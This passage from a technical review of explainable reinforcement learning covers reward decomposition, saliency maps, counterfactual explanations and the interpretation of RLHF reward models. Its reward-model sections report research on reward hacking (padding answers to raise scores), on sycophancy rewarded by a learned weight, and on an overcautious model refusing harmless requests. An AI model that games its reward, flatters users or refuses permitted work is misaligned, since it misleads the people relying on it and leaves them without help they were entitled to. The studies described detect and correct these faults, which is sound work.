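A programmer can check the split by running the old and new reward functions on the same recorded steps. The parts should add up to the original reward at every step, and a mismatch will reveal a missing term or a wrong weight. This test won't catch swapped labels, because switching the labels on the two tanks' penalties doesn't change the total. To catch a swap, the programmer can change the level in one tank and see which penalty changes.

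TalkToAgent's forward simulation follows only the most likely future. This may be enough for water tanks, but in the video example it would show either a full stall or no stall, rather than a one-in-ten risk of one. When chance matters, the programmer can instead use the rewritten reward function with CrystalBox.

### Learning a split without reward code

Sometimes the programmer has no reward code at all, only a number such as a game score. Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, train a network to divide the reward in each state among a chosen number of parts:

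R_i(s) = R(s) × share_i(s)

The shares are positive and add up to 1, so the parts always add up to the reward. To choose the best split, the method trains a separate policy for each part. A split scores well if each policy collects a lot of its own part and little of the others.

Grimm and Singh first tried this on a small grid with a reward in each corner. With two parts, the network divided the grid into halves, and with four parts it gave each corner its own part. Some training runs failed, including one that put all four corners into a single part and left the other three empty. Failed runs had lower scores, so they trained four splits for each experiment and kept the best.

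In three Atari games, the parts mostly corresponded to areas of the screen. In Seaquest, for example, one part might cover rewards the player collects on the left and another those on the right. The scoring favours such splits because separate policies can easily collect rewards in different places. The method does not name the parts, and someone looking at a part's map can describe where its rewards occur but not necessarily what they are for.

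A more serious problem is that the method can't recover rewards that cancel out. If a car earns 3 for speed and loses 2 for fuel in one step, the network receives only the total of 1. It can only divide that total into positive shares, so no split will show the gain of 3 and the loss of 2. A programmer would want an explanation to show this trade-off. In the Atari experiments, Grimm and Singh also limited rewards to between 0 and 1, which would remove a crash penalty.

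Each learned policy pursues only one part of the reward, so its values have the same fault as HRA's and do not describe the original agent. The programmer would still need something like CrystalBox to estimate component values for the agent's actual policy. Grimm and Singh designed the method to produce policies that another agent could use as ready-made skills, not to explain agents, and using those policies sped up early learning in two of the three games.

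### Why a language model's score is a different case

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and a network called a *reward model* learns to give the preferred response a higher score. The developers then train the language model, often with PPO, to write responses that score highly. The score is a single number with no predefined components, because the reward model learned it from these comparisons.

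A breakdown of this score explains the reward for a finished response, whereas a component value is an expected future reward. If each word counts as an action, component values would show how much reward of each type the model can expect after writing "Certainly" instead of "Unfortunately", a comparison that a breakdown of the final score doesn't provide.

If the whole response counts as one action and nothing follows it, its score and its Q-value are the same. Training changes a language model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely, but the model normally doesn't score possible responses and choose the highest. A breakdown of the score can therefore show what the training encouraged, but not directly why the model wrote a particular response. In a longer conversation, the breakdown also leaves out a response's effect on later ones.

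### Reward models with named scores

Some developers build named parts into the reward model. *SAFER* (2025) gives the example of ArmoRM, which has separate scores for qualities such as honesty and safety. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. Their experiments used the 89 criteria most relevant to the test prompts. A language model scores each response on every criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of these scores.

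To set the weights, Gaebler and colleagues asked each model they planned to train to rank responses according to the constitution, then fitted the weights to its rankings. For one model, Gemma 3 12B, the weight on sycophancy came out positive, although the constitution discourages telling users what they want to hear. The error was easy to see because sycophancy had its own weight. The researchers changed this weight to a penalty, used the new reward to select responses and trained the model on them. Afterwards, the model's ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it, even for written arguments, which the researchers had left out of training.

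The reward is the weighted sum of the scores, so the breakdown gives each score's exact contribution. The scores themselves are less certain because an opaque language model assigns them. Sycophancy is especially hard to judge from one response, since a model may agree with a user who happens to be right. To score it, the grader also looks at how the model responds when the prompt omits the user's opinion.

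Changing one weight can affect more than one behaviour. When Gaebler and colleagues increased the weight on helpfulness, the models became more helpful but also more willing to assist with harmful requests. Their method selected the best of a fixed set of responses instead of using reinforcement learning. They leave open whether a model optimised more strongly for high scores would learn to exploit errors in the grading.

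### Breaking down a reward after training

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) start with a finished language model and do not need its reward model. They aim to detect *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without improving its answers, for example by padding them.

The method first reconstructs the reward from how reinforcement learning changed the model's behaviour. For each prompt, it takes one response from the finished model and four from the version before reinforcement learning. A new network learns to give the finished model's response the highest score. If training made long answers much more common, for instance, the network will learn to give long answers high scores.

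The network's last step is a weighted sum of its internal activations, but a single activation rarely has a clear meaning. Beigi and colleagues therefore train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that re-expresses the activations as a small number of active features taken from a large set. Each feature has a fixed weight ω_i and a strength f_i in a given response, and the score is approximately:

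R = ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + constant

To name a feature, they collect the 100 pieces of text that activate it most and have GPT-4o describe what they have in common. With the names in place, two responses to the same prompt can be compared in much the same way as two actions in an RDX. Here is an invented example:

| Feature | Weight | Strength in short answer | Strength in long answer | Difference, long minus short |
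|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Repeating the question | 1 | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Unnecessary caveats | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | +1 |

The long answer scores 3 points higher, entirely because of padding. Comparing responses to different prompts would be less reliable. Beigi and colleagues prove that their method determines the reward only up to a constant that can differ for each prompt, so a response to one prompt may score higher than a response to another only because of that constant.

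The method needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of hacking to find the features responsible for it. A feature is flagged if it raises the score on these examples and its average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above normal. For a model that wrote overlong answers, the method found 22 such features, including ones for repetition and needless caveats. Because it needs examples, it can't be relied on to find a kind of hacking that nobody has noticed yet.

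Beigi and colleagues checked the reconstruction on five known reward models. The reconstructed and real scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89, and the same response scored higher on both in 84% to 88% of pairs. The flagged features also separated hacked responses from normal ones better than the original score or a simple rule such as length did. Penalizing the flagged features in an overcautious model cut its refusal rate on harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2% without making it less likely to refuse harmful ones. This is good evidence that the features affect behaviour, though not that GPT-4o named each one correctly.

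IR³'s features come from a network trained to imitate the effect of the original reward. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) instead builds the sparse autoencoder into the reward model, which then calculates its score from the features. This makes the explanation intrinsic.

Whether a breakdown reflects cause and effect depends on where it splits the reward model. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, divided the scores of two existing reward models among 64 internal components, whose contributions added up exactly to the score. Nadaf then replaced each component's activity with its activity on a worse response and measured how much the score changed. Components with large contributions did not tend to have large effects, and in one model the relationship was slightly negative. In one comparison, the last block of the network contributed the most,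 5.6 points, but replacing its activity had almost no effect. Replacing the first block's activity changed the score by about 30 points, because every later block depends on it.

Nadaf ran this test on only three pairs of responses per model, so the exact correlations mean little. The problem is also less severe for IR³, which splits the activations just before the final sum, so removing a feature changes the score by exactly that feature's contribution. But the breakdown still doesn't explain how the earlier layers turned the text into features.

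### Tracing a response to human preferences

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trace a bad response to particular human comparisons in the training data. A feature called "unnecessary caveats" doesn't identify the comparisons from which the reward model learned to favour caveats. The paper's method uses the reward model's final activations, whereas some other attribution methods leave out data and retrain.

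For each training comparison, the method subtracts the activations for the rejected response from those for the preferred one. The resulting list of numbers represents what the person's choice favoured. The method then looks for a small set of comparisons whose weighted average matches the activations for the bad response, starting with the closest and adding more until a match is possible.

For example, suppose the activations measure only length and confidence, and a bad response has the values (2, 1). One comparison favoured length, with a difference of (3, 0), and another favoured confidence, with a difference of (1, 2). The bad response's values are the average of these differences, so each comparison gets a weight of one half. If the reward model gives 1 point per unit of length and 2 per unit of confidence, the comparisons are worth 3 and 5 points, and their average is 4, the same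 as the bad response's score. The explanation is that the reward model learned to favour such a response from these two comparisons.

Sometimes no weighted average matches the response, even one that draws on all the training data. The method then explains the closest point it can match, which may be some distance from the actual response. A match shows only that the comparisons resemble the response in the reward model's activations, not that the response would disappear without them.

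Liu and colleagues test their explanations by using them to correct the model. They partly reverse the reward model's training on the comparisons they found, then use the corrected reward model to retrain the language model on the prompts with bad responses, while keeping its behaviour on other prompts close to what it was. In a dialogue task, GPT-4 compared the responses of a small model trained by PPO with those of the version before reinforcement learning. It preferred the PPO-trained model's responses 68% of the time before the correction and 78.5% after it. Across all the experiments, GPT-4 preferred the corrected models 73% to 81% of the time on the prompts that originally had bad responses.

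Liu and colleagues take this improvement as evidence that the explanations are faithful. But extra training on difficult prompts could help even if the method picked the wrong comparisons. A programmer can check this by reversing the training on an equal number of randomly chosen comparisons and seeing whether the responses improve as much.

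## Using saliency maps to see which inputs matter

The car that brakes on a clear road may predict a crash because of a shadow, a parked van or a smear on the camera lens. Its component values can't identify the cause, but a saliency map can narrow it down by highlighting the most influential parts of the image.

Some methods calculate the map from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed very slightly. This is fast, but in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) found these maps of game-playing agents hard to interpret. Following a gradient tends to lead to images that could never occur in the game, so they instead change the image in a way that a person can picture.

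### Blurring one patch at a time

The program blurs a small patch of the current image, runs the network on the original and the blurred version, and compares the outputs. It repeats this across the image and colours each patch by how much the output changed. Blurring hides a patch less completely than a grey square would, but it doesn't add new edges or a new colour. For example, blurring the ball in Pong only removes some of the information about where the ball is.

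If the network gives each action *a* a score z_a, the saliency of the patch at position (i, j) is:

S(i, j) = ½ Σ_a (z_a − z′_a)²

where z′_a is the score after blurring. Greydanus and colleagues also draw a second map from the critic's estimate of the state's value, using ½(V − V′)². They blur only one patch for every five pixels in each direction, so an 80 × 80 image takes 256 blurred versions instead of 6,400.

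To test the method on behavior with a known cause, the researchers trained agents to copy an expert player and added a row of "hint pixels" that revealed the expert's likely move. Control agents received random hints. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the maps showed clearly which agents relied on the hints. Before seeing the maps, 48% of 31 students thought the agent with the useful hints had the more robust strategy in Breakout. Afterwards, 26% did.

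### Asking about the chosen action

The formula adds up the changes for all actions, so it also highlights features that have little to do with the agent's choice. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the chess program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's own queen plays no part in the trap, but the older methods mark it as important because removing it makes every move worse.

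Their method, SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), asks two questions about each feature. The first is whether removing it makes the chosen action less attractive relative to the others. SARFA converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b)

and calculates Δp, the drop in the chosen action's share when the feature is removed. The second question is whether the removal also rearranges the other actions. SARFA leaves out the chosen action, recalculates the shares of the rest before and after the change, and measures how far they differ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, which is 0 if they are identical. It then combines the two answers:

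K = 1 / (1 + D)  and  S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The score is high only if Δp and K are both high.

Suppose the braking car has the Q-values in the first row below, and a programmer blurs three things in the image, one at a time. The numbers are invented, and the fifth column shows the result of applying the earlier formula to the Q-values.

| Blurred | Brake | Keep speed | Accelerate | Sum over all actions | Δp | K | SARFA |
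|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 | 0 | – | – | – | – |
| Shadow on the road | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Sign showing that the destination is near | 0 | −1 | −2 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Speed-limit sign | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The older formula scores the destination sign highest, although the car brakes with or without it. Blurring the sign lowers all three Q-values equally, so SARFA gives it a score of 0. SARFA scores the shadow highest because blurring it lowers only the Q-value for braking.

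SARFA's treatment of the speed-limit sign is more debatable. Blurring the sign doesn't change the value of braking, but it makes accelerating the best action. SARFA reduces the sign's score because blurring it changes the values of the other actions. The lower score suits someone who wants to know what the value of braking depends on, but someone who asks why the car didn't accelerate needs to know about the sign.

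Puri and colleagues gave 40 chess players 15 puzzles, some with maps and some without. The players solved 72% with SARFA's maps, 57% without maps, and only 41% with maps from the method of Greydanus and colleagues, so a poor map can be worse than no map. The experiment shows that SARFA points people to useful pieces. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, since a map could highlight the pieces that matter to a good player without showing what the program relied on.

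### One map for each component value

A programmer can combine saliency maps with reward decomposition by drawing a separate map for each component value. Because component values add up to the Q-value, so do the changes in them:

Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a) = Σ_c [Q_c(s, a) − Q_c(s′, a)]

This holds only if the program keeps the sign of each change and doesn't square the changes. The same subtraction works for an RDX. In the earlier example, the crash and fuel components favoured braking by 0.9 and 0.1, and progress favoured keeping speed by 0.9. If blurring the shadow reduces the crash difference to 0 and leaves the others alone, the car will prefer to keep its speed by 0.8. The programmer then knows that the shadow affects the choice through the expected crash penalty.

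*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) builds such maps for a simple strategy game. The agent controls a tank and must attack one of four quadrants at each decision. It has six reward types, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones, with a separate network for each. To make the maps, the program changes a property of a whole object rather than blurring pixels. It can remove a tank, turn a friend into an enemy, make a large object small, swap a city for a fort, or change an object's health by 30%. The maps show which property of an object matters as well as where the object is. For example, the agent's expected damage to friends might depend on whether a fort is friendly but not on its size.

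Five saliency maps for each of six reward types and four actions make 120 maps per decision, so a viewing tool should let the programmer pick a reward bar first and then show only its maps. Anderson and colleagues divided each map by the largest value of its kind found in 16,855 episodes to make colours comparable across maps. After this rescaling, a bright object on the map for a minor reward type may still have only a small effect on the Q-value. In their user study, only participants who saw both bars and maps described the agent significantly better than a control group.

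A related approach, *Advantage Actor-Critic with Reasoner* (2023), needs no reward types. It adds a network that assigns a purpose to each action, such as "hovering", and draws a saliency map for that purpose.

### Learning which parts of the state belong to which reward

Maps of component values can also highlight something that looks like a mistake. In *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on Gopher, a game in which a farmer earns 0.8 for hitting a gopher and 0.15 for filling its holes. When the farmer had just filled a hole, the map for the hole-filling component highlighted the scoreboard. Lu and colleagues call this a confusion of cause and effect, because filling the hole changes the score and not the other way round. But a network can learn to rely on a scoreboard, in which case the map would accurately show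 a flaw in the agent.

Their remedy is to learn the link between inputs and reward types during training. For each type, a mask keeps only some features of the state. Training favours masks that keep just enough features to predict that type of reward and overlap little with one another. The program also alters parts of the image that the programmer knows to be irrelevant, such as the score, and trains the features to stay the same despite these changes.

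The R-Mask version trains its masks to predict immediate rewards while the agent still sees the full state. In Gopher, these masks picked out the farmer and the gopher more precisely than ordinary saliency maps did. To check faithfulness, Lu and colleagues measured how often the agent would choose the same action from the masked state as from the full one. It did so in 85% of cases in Gopher but only 66% in Ms. Pac-Man. When the masks were not pushed to be small and separate, the Ms. Pac-Man figure rose to 88%. Separate masks suit that game poorly because Ms. Pac-Man can eat ghosts only after eating an energy pill, so the pill matters to both rewards.

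Q-Mask, the other version, shows the agent only the masked state, which ties the explanation directly to the decision. Its agent scored 19.8 in Ms. Pac-Man, compared with 27.9 for R-Mask, and its masks in Gopher were less distinct. But Q-Mask better recovered the true causes in a small grid game where Lu and colleagues knew them. For now, the method is more promising for tasks whose rewards have clearly separate causes.

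### When people read too much into a map

People can easily invent a story about what an agent is trying to do from a bright area on a saliency map. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about agents. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were hard to test, such as a claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

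Atrey and colleagues then tested three such claims. They used ToyBox, a set of Atari games in which a researcher can edit the game's state, so every altered image is one the game could produce. They drew gradient maps, blur maps and maps based on masking whole objects.

| What the map seemed to show | What they changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A Breakout agent aims at gaps in the wall of bricks | They moved the bricks sideways, and mirrored the scene | The highlight did not follow the gap reliably |
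| An Amidar agent uses the displayed score as a guide | They froze the score, ran it backwards, reset it or made it random | The agent earned less, by varying amounts, but the maps barely changed |
| An Amidar agent watches enemies that come close | They moved enemies nearer and farther away | Distance had almost no effect on the highlight |

The claim about enemies failed even before the intervention. Over 1,000 frames, Atrey and colleagues found no substantial correlation between an enemy's distance and its brightness on the saliency map, so viewers had seen a pattern that wasn't there. In the score test, the map correctly highlighted the score as important, since changing it hurt the agent's performance. However, the score's brightness did not show how the agent used it or how much a particular change would hurt performance.

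The Breakout test is the weakest evidence against the maps themselves. It assumes that an agent that has learned to aim at gaps will treat all gaps alike, but the agent may have learned this only for the side of the screen where its gaps usually appear. The map could then be accurate even though the general claim that the agent aims at gaps is false. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but can't explain it without other evidence.

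### Checking the map against the network

A map can also misrepresent the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes replacing the network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer, and drawing the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't show what the network learned. On image classifiers, plain gradients passed this test, but guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in a picture without using a trained network.

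*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the result depends on the images. Guided backpropagation passed too when each picture had two objects, only one of which determined the right answer. A picture with a single object on a plain background is a weak test because nearly any map will highlight the object. A programmer should therefore run the check on scenes from the agent's own task, preferably crowded ones.

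In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) compared five methods that alter the input, using deep Q-networks for four Atari games. Most passed the randomization test, except the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, whose maps depended little on the output layer, where the network makes its final comparison of actions. The method's formula caused this, not the blur. When Huber and colleagues measured the change for the chosen action alone, the maps depended much more on that layer, which supports the criticism behind SARFA.

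They also measured faithfulness by hiding the whole image and uncovering it 84 pixels at a time, starting with the pixels that the map ranked highest. If the map is good, the agent's output for its original action should recover quickly. They tracked the Q-value and the *advantage*, which is how much the action's value exceeds the state's overall value. SARFA generally did best on the advantage, and a method that covers square patches did best on the Q-value, as long as black pixels hid the image.

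The ranking did not hold when random noise replaced the black pixels. In Pac-Man, SARFA scored 1.7 on the advantage with black pixels, far above the 0.06 of randomly drawn maps. With noise it scored −0.74, below the random maps' −0.22. When Huber and colleagues also used noise to make SARFA's maps, the score rose to 1.12, but these maps did poorly on the test with black pixels. Each map shows how sensitive the agent is to one kind of change. For the braking car, covering part of the road with black adds a dark patch that the agent may treat as another shadow.

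### Measuring attention over the course of training

Recent work tries to measure many saliency maps instead of relying on impressions from single ones. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows how an agent's attention develops during training. It cites an earlier comparison in which the maps of PPO agents gradually became more like records of where people look, and agents with more similar maps tended to play better. Saulières notes that such comparisons can also help explain an agent's failures. Measuring many maps prevents a researcher from picking out a striking frame, but any fault in how the maps are made also affects the measurements.

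Some papers use saliency maps to train agents rather than to explain them. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps only the pixels with the largest gradients and uses the masked images to teach an agent which regions matter. Better performance after such training would show that the maps help the agent learn, but not that a person can use them to tell why the agent took an action.

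### Adding maps to policy summaries

A saliency map covers one decision, so adding maps to the clips in a policy summary seems natural. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tested this with 133 people and three Pac-Man agents. One agent had the normal reward, one earned rewards only for power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. Participants saw either randomly chosen clips or clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with or without maps. They said which objects mattered most to each agent and which agent in each pair played better.

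The choice of clips mattered much more than the maps. Without maps, the average score for naming objects was 1.5 with random clips and 2.5 with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. Adding maps left the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV score almost unchanged, at 2.55, and didn't improve the score for random clips either. With random clips, the share of correct choices between agents was 54% without maps and 65% with them, but this difference was not statistically significant. Septon and colleagues cited the weak result for maps as their reason for combining summaries with reward decomposition instead.

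Several features of the study may have made the maps less helpful. Each map appeared only briefly in a video, and most participants didn't mention the maps when justifying their answers. In pilot studies, some people took widely spread highlights as a sign of a careful agent, when the agent had actually not learned what to look at. The maps came from a method that traces the output back through the network's layers, and the researchers found in sanity checks that it did not distinguish well between actions. However, the maps did help more participants notice that the agents relied mostly on the area around Pac-Man. The study is good evidence against showing untrained users raw heat maps in a video, but it doesn't show how useful a still map would be to a programmer investigating one decision.

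### Turning a map into a test

That programmer can use a map to quickly find something worth testing. Atrey and colleagues recommend writing the claim in three parts: what is salient, what the agent has learned about it, and what behaviour results. For the braking car, the claim might be that the shadow is salient because the agent has learned to treat dark patches on the road as obstacles, and so brakes for them.

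This claim can be tested by editing the scene in the simulator. If it is true, the car should no longer brake when the programmer removes the shadow or moves it off the road, but it should brake for a dark patch of another shape. Changing something the map did not highlight, such as the trees, should make no difference. Editing the scene is better than painting over pixels because it keeps the sun, the shadow and the rest of the image consistent. If the agent has a memory, each run should start before the shadow comes into view, or the car may brake for a shadow it has already seen.

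The programmer should repeat the changes in many scenes, since the agent may react to shadows only in one lane or at one time of day, and record the component values as well as the action. If the car keeps braking without the shadow, the claim is wrong, even if the shadow was bright on the map. If the car stops braking but the crash values stay the same, the shadow matters for some reason other than an expected crash, and reducing the crash penalty would be the wrong fix.

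## Using counterfactuals to see what would change the action

Editing a scene by hand tests only the changes a programmer has already thought of. Counterfactual methods search automatically for a change that would alter the agent's action. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) defines a *counterfactual state* as a minimally changed version *s′* of the current state *s* in which the agent's policy picks a different action, *a′* instead of *a*.

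*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which Pac-Man doesn't take the shortest path to a pill in the top right corner. The agent may be avoiding a ghost, or it may not have learned the shortest path. In the counterfactual state, the ghost is gone and Pac-Man takes the shortest path, so the ghost was probably the reason for the detour.

An RDX for the same moment would leave the ghost in place and compare the detour with the shortest path. Suppose the detour's value is 6 higher on the dying component and 2 lower on the pills component. The programmer learns that the agent expects a serious risk on the shortest path and how much reward it gives up to avoid it, but not which ghost creates the risk. A counterfactual state can identify the ghost, but it doesn't show whether the decision was close because it gives no amounts.

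The simplest way to find a counterfactual is to search recorded games for the most similar state in which the agent acted differently. The result is always a real game state, but it may not be very similar to the original. Olson and colleagues searched 25 million frames of Space Invaders, and some of the closest matches had an extra alien on the far side of the screen or came from a game that had just restarted. So they generate new images instead.

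### Hiding the action and putting it back

Olson and colleagues build on an earlier method that encodes a picture of a flower without its colour and redraws the same flower in any colour. In their version, the agent's action takes the place of the colour.

An encoder E turns a game image *s* into 16 numbers, E(s). A generator G redraws the image from these numbers and the probabilities π(s) that the agent gives to its actions. Training reduces the average difference between the redrawn image and the original:

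L_AE = ‖G(E(s), π(s)) − s‖²

This loss is not enough, because the encoder can store everything about the image in E(s), and the generator then ignores the action probabilities. A third network, the discriminator D, therefore learns to predict the probabilities from E(s), while the encoder learns to make this prediction as uncertain as possible:

L_D = ‖D(E(s)) − π(s)‖²  and  L_Adv = −λ H(D(E(s)))

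H is the entropy, which is highest when all actions look equally likely. After training, E(s) contains little information about the agent's choice, so the generator must get that information from π(s). If the weight λ is too small, a new action hardly changes the image, and if it is too large, the images become unrealistic.

To make a counterfactual, the program keeps E(s) and gives the generator different action probabilities. Simply setting the probability of the new action to 1 can produce a poor image, so the program looks for probabilities that the agent might really produce. It starts from the activations in the agent's own network and changes them gradually until the new action becomes likely. A further network, a Wasserstein autoencoder, compresses the activations so that small steps lead to plausible ones. With w₀ for the compressed activations in the original state, the program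 looks for the *w* that minimizes

‖w − w₀‖² + log(1 − π(w, a′))

The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as *a′* becomes more probable.

Thirty people rated the generated Space Invaders images at 4.0 on a six-point scale of realism, compared with 4.97 for real images. But some images fail badly. In the submarine game Seaquest, the generator once drew two submarines, although its training images never showed more than one. Huber and colleagues also point out that nothing in the training directly requires the finished image to make the agent choose the new action.

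### Treating each action as a kind of image

Huber and colleagues use a simpler approach. They record many states and group them by the action the agent chose. Changing a state in which Pac-Man goes left into one in which he goes right is then like turning a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra without altering the background. StarGAN, an existing system for translating between several kinds of image, can do this in one step.

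Its generator takes a state and a target action and produces a new state, G(s, a′). Its discriminator has two outputs. D_src rates how real a state looks, and D_cls estimates which action the agent would choose in it. The generator learns by reducing a weighted sum of three losses:

L_adv = E[D_src(s)] − E[D_src(G(s, a′))]

L_cls = E[−log D_cls(a′ given G(s, a′))]

L_rec = E[‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖₁]

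The first loss, which also has a term that stabilizes training, falls when generated states look real. The second falls when they appear to lead to the target action. The third measures how much a state differs from the original after the generator translates it to the new action and back, which discourages changes unrelated to the action. The discriminator learns to tell real states from generated ones and to predict the agent's recorded choices.

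Huber and colleagues prepared the recordings by removing duplicates and random exploratory moves and using equal numbers of states for each action. When they skipped these steps for one Pac-Man agent, the share of generated states that produced the intended action fell from 59% to 45%.

Across five agents, this share was 46% to 70%, compared with 17% to 28% for Olson and colleagues' method. The agents had five or six possible actions, so the newer method does much better than chance, but at least three in ten of its explanations are still false. A programmer should run every generated state through the agent and discard those that don't produce the intended action. This check is imperfect for agents that use several frames to detect movement. Huber and colleagues generated one frame and gave the agent four copies of it, so the agent saw a scene in which nothing moved.

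### Finding states the agent can reach

A realistic state that changes the action may still be of little use. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) describes a car that crashes but would have been safe in either neighbouring lane. Another car was blocking the left lane, so only the right-lane counterfactual shows how the first car could have avoided the crash. A counterfactual can also stop being true by the time someone acts on it. For example, a bank may change its loan conditions before an applicant has met them all.

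To avoid these problems, Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, search for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state *x* to one in which the agent chooses *a′*. They score each sequence A on three quantities, all of which should be low:

- R is the number of actions in the sequence.
- F is 1 minus the probability that the agent would choose these actions itself, which the program derives from the Q-values.
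- S is 1 minus the probability that the agent chooses *a′* at the end of the sequence.

The total is L = αR + βF + γS, where α, β and γ are weights.

One of their test games has a 5 × 5 grid on which the agent must shoot a dragon. Trees and walls can block the shot, and trees sometimes grow back. Suppose the agent moves up and someone asks when it would shoot instead. With invented numbers, equal weights and R divided by a limit of 20 actions, the program might compare these two routes:

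| Route | Actions | R | Agent would take it | F | Agent then shoots | S | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk around the tree | 3 | 0.15 | 60% | 0.4 | 9 times in 10 | 0.1 | 0.65 |
| Chop down the tree | 1 | 0.05 | 10% | 0.9 | 6 times in 10 | 0.4 | 1.35 |

RACCER would show the state at the end of the first route because, although chopping is quicker, the agent rarely does it and the tree may grow back. To find such routes, RACCER builds a search tree of possible futures and spends most of its time on the promising branches. It estimates S by simulating each route several times.

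On this grid, every counterfactual from RACCER obeyed the rules of the game and produced the intended action. Of GANterfactual-RL's counterfactuals, 76% obeyed the rules and 58% produced the intended action. However, RACCER found a counterfactual in only 75% of cases. In about two thirds of the remaining cases, no counterfactual existed because a well-trained agent would never take the intended action.

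Reachability matters more to someone who wants advice than to a programmer looking for a bug. No driving action removes a shadow from the road, so for the braking car, RACCER could only show a later moment, after the car had passed the shadow, when its speed and the traffic might also have changed. A programmer who can edit the simulator will learn more from an unreachable state that differs only in the shadow.

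*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compares the two approaches on a more practical task, in which an agent trained with PPO moves rental bikes between five stations. GANterfactual-RL took more than half a day to train, then produced each counterfactual in under a millisecond. But 18% of its counterfactuals were impossible because they broke constraints such as the number of bikes a station can hold. Three versions of RACCER produced only possible states but took 35 to 191 seconds per counterfactual.

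None of the methods changed few enough features for a reader to tell which changes mattered. The state has 38 features. On average, the original RACCER changed 31% of them (about 12) and GANterfactual-RL changed 69% (about 26). A programmer could restore the original feature values one at a time and keep only the changes needed to alter the action, although some of the resulting states may be impossible.

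### Changing what the agent did earlier

After a crash, it is often useful to know what the agent should have done differently a few moments before. ACTER takes the last few actions before a failure (five in its highway-driving test) and searches for a similar sequence that avoids it. The new sequence must avoid the failure in an exact replay, with every other car behaving as it did before. Among the sequences that pass, ACTER favors those that change few actions, change them only slightly, change the most recent ones, and still work when the other cars behave differently.

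These aims can conflict, since a small late correction may be less reliable than a larger early one. ACTER therefore uses an evolutionary algorithm, NSGA-II. It starts with slightly altered copies of the failed sequence and repeatedly combines and mutates the best ones. At the end, it keeps each sequence unless another is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. A user might then see that either slowing down or changing lanes would have prevented the crash. ACTER found a solution for 89% of 247 crashes, with an average of 2.4 alternatives per crash. When Gajcin and Dusparic varied the traffic, the alternatives avoided the crash 85% of the time.

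These sequences reveal much more about the road than about the policy, because ACTER doesn't check whether the agent would ever choose them. If slowing down two steps earlier would have prevented the crash, the programmer still has to find out why the agent kept its speed, and an RDX for that earlier step would be a good place to start.

Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to actions that are amounts, such as insulin doses. They train a new policy to maximize

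G(τ′) − λ Σ |a_t − a′_t| / (|a_t| + δ)

where G(τ′) is the total reward of the new course of treatment, a_t and a′_t are the original and new doses at step *t*, and δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. In one example, slightly different doses over an hour raised the reward from 12.8 to 13.7. The new policy can also follow fixed rules, such as giving 0.03 units whenever blood glucose falls below 100. Dong and colleagues count a case as a success if at least one of several simulated alternatives earns more than the original. Since results vary by chance, one better run may be luck, and a programmer should compare averages over many runs.

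Users may also want to ask about a general style rather than particular actions. TalkToAgent, the language-model system that splits reward code, lets them ask what would happen if the controller were more aggressive or more conservative. Kim and colleagues note that the system can then compare the two controllers by reward type, which would show where the more conservative one does better or worse.

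### What the user studies found

Counterfactual methods are still under-represented in explainable reinforcement learning, as Saulières notes, and only a few studies have tested them on people.

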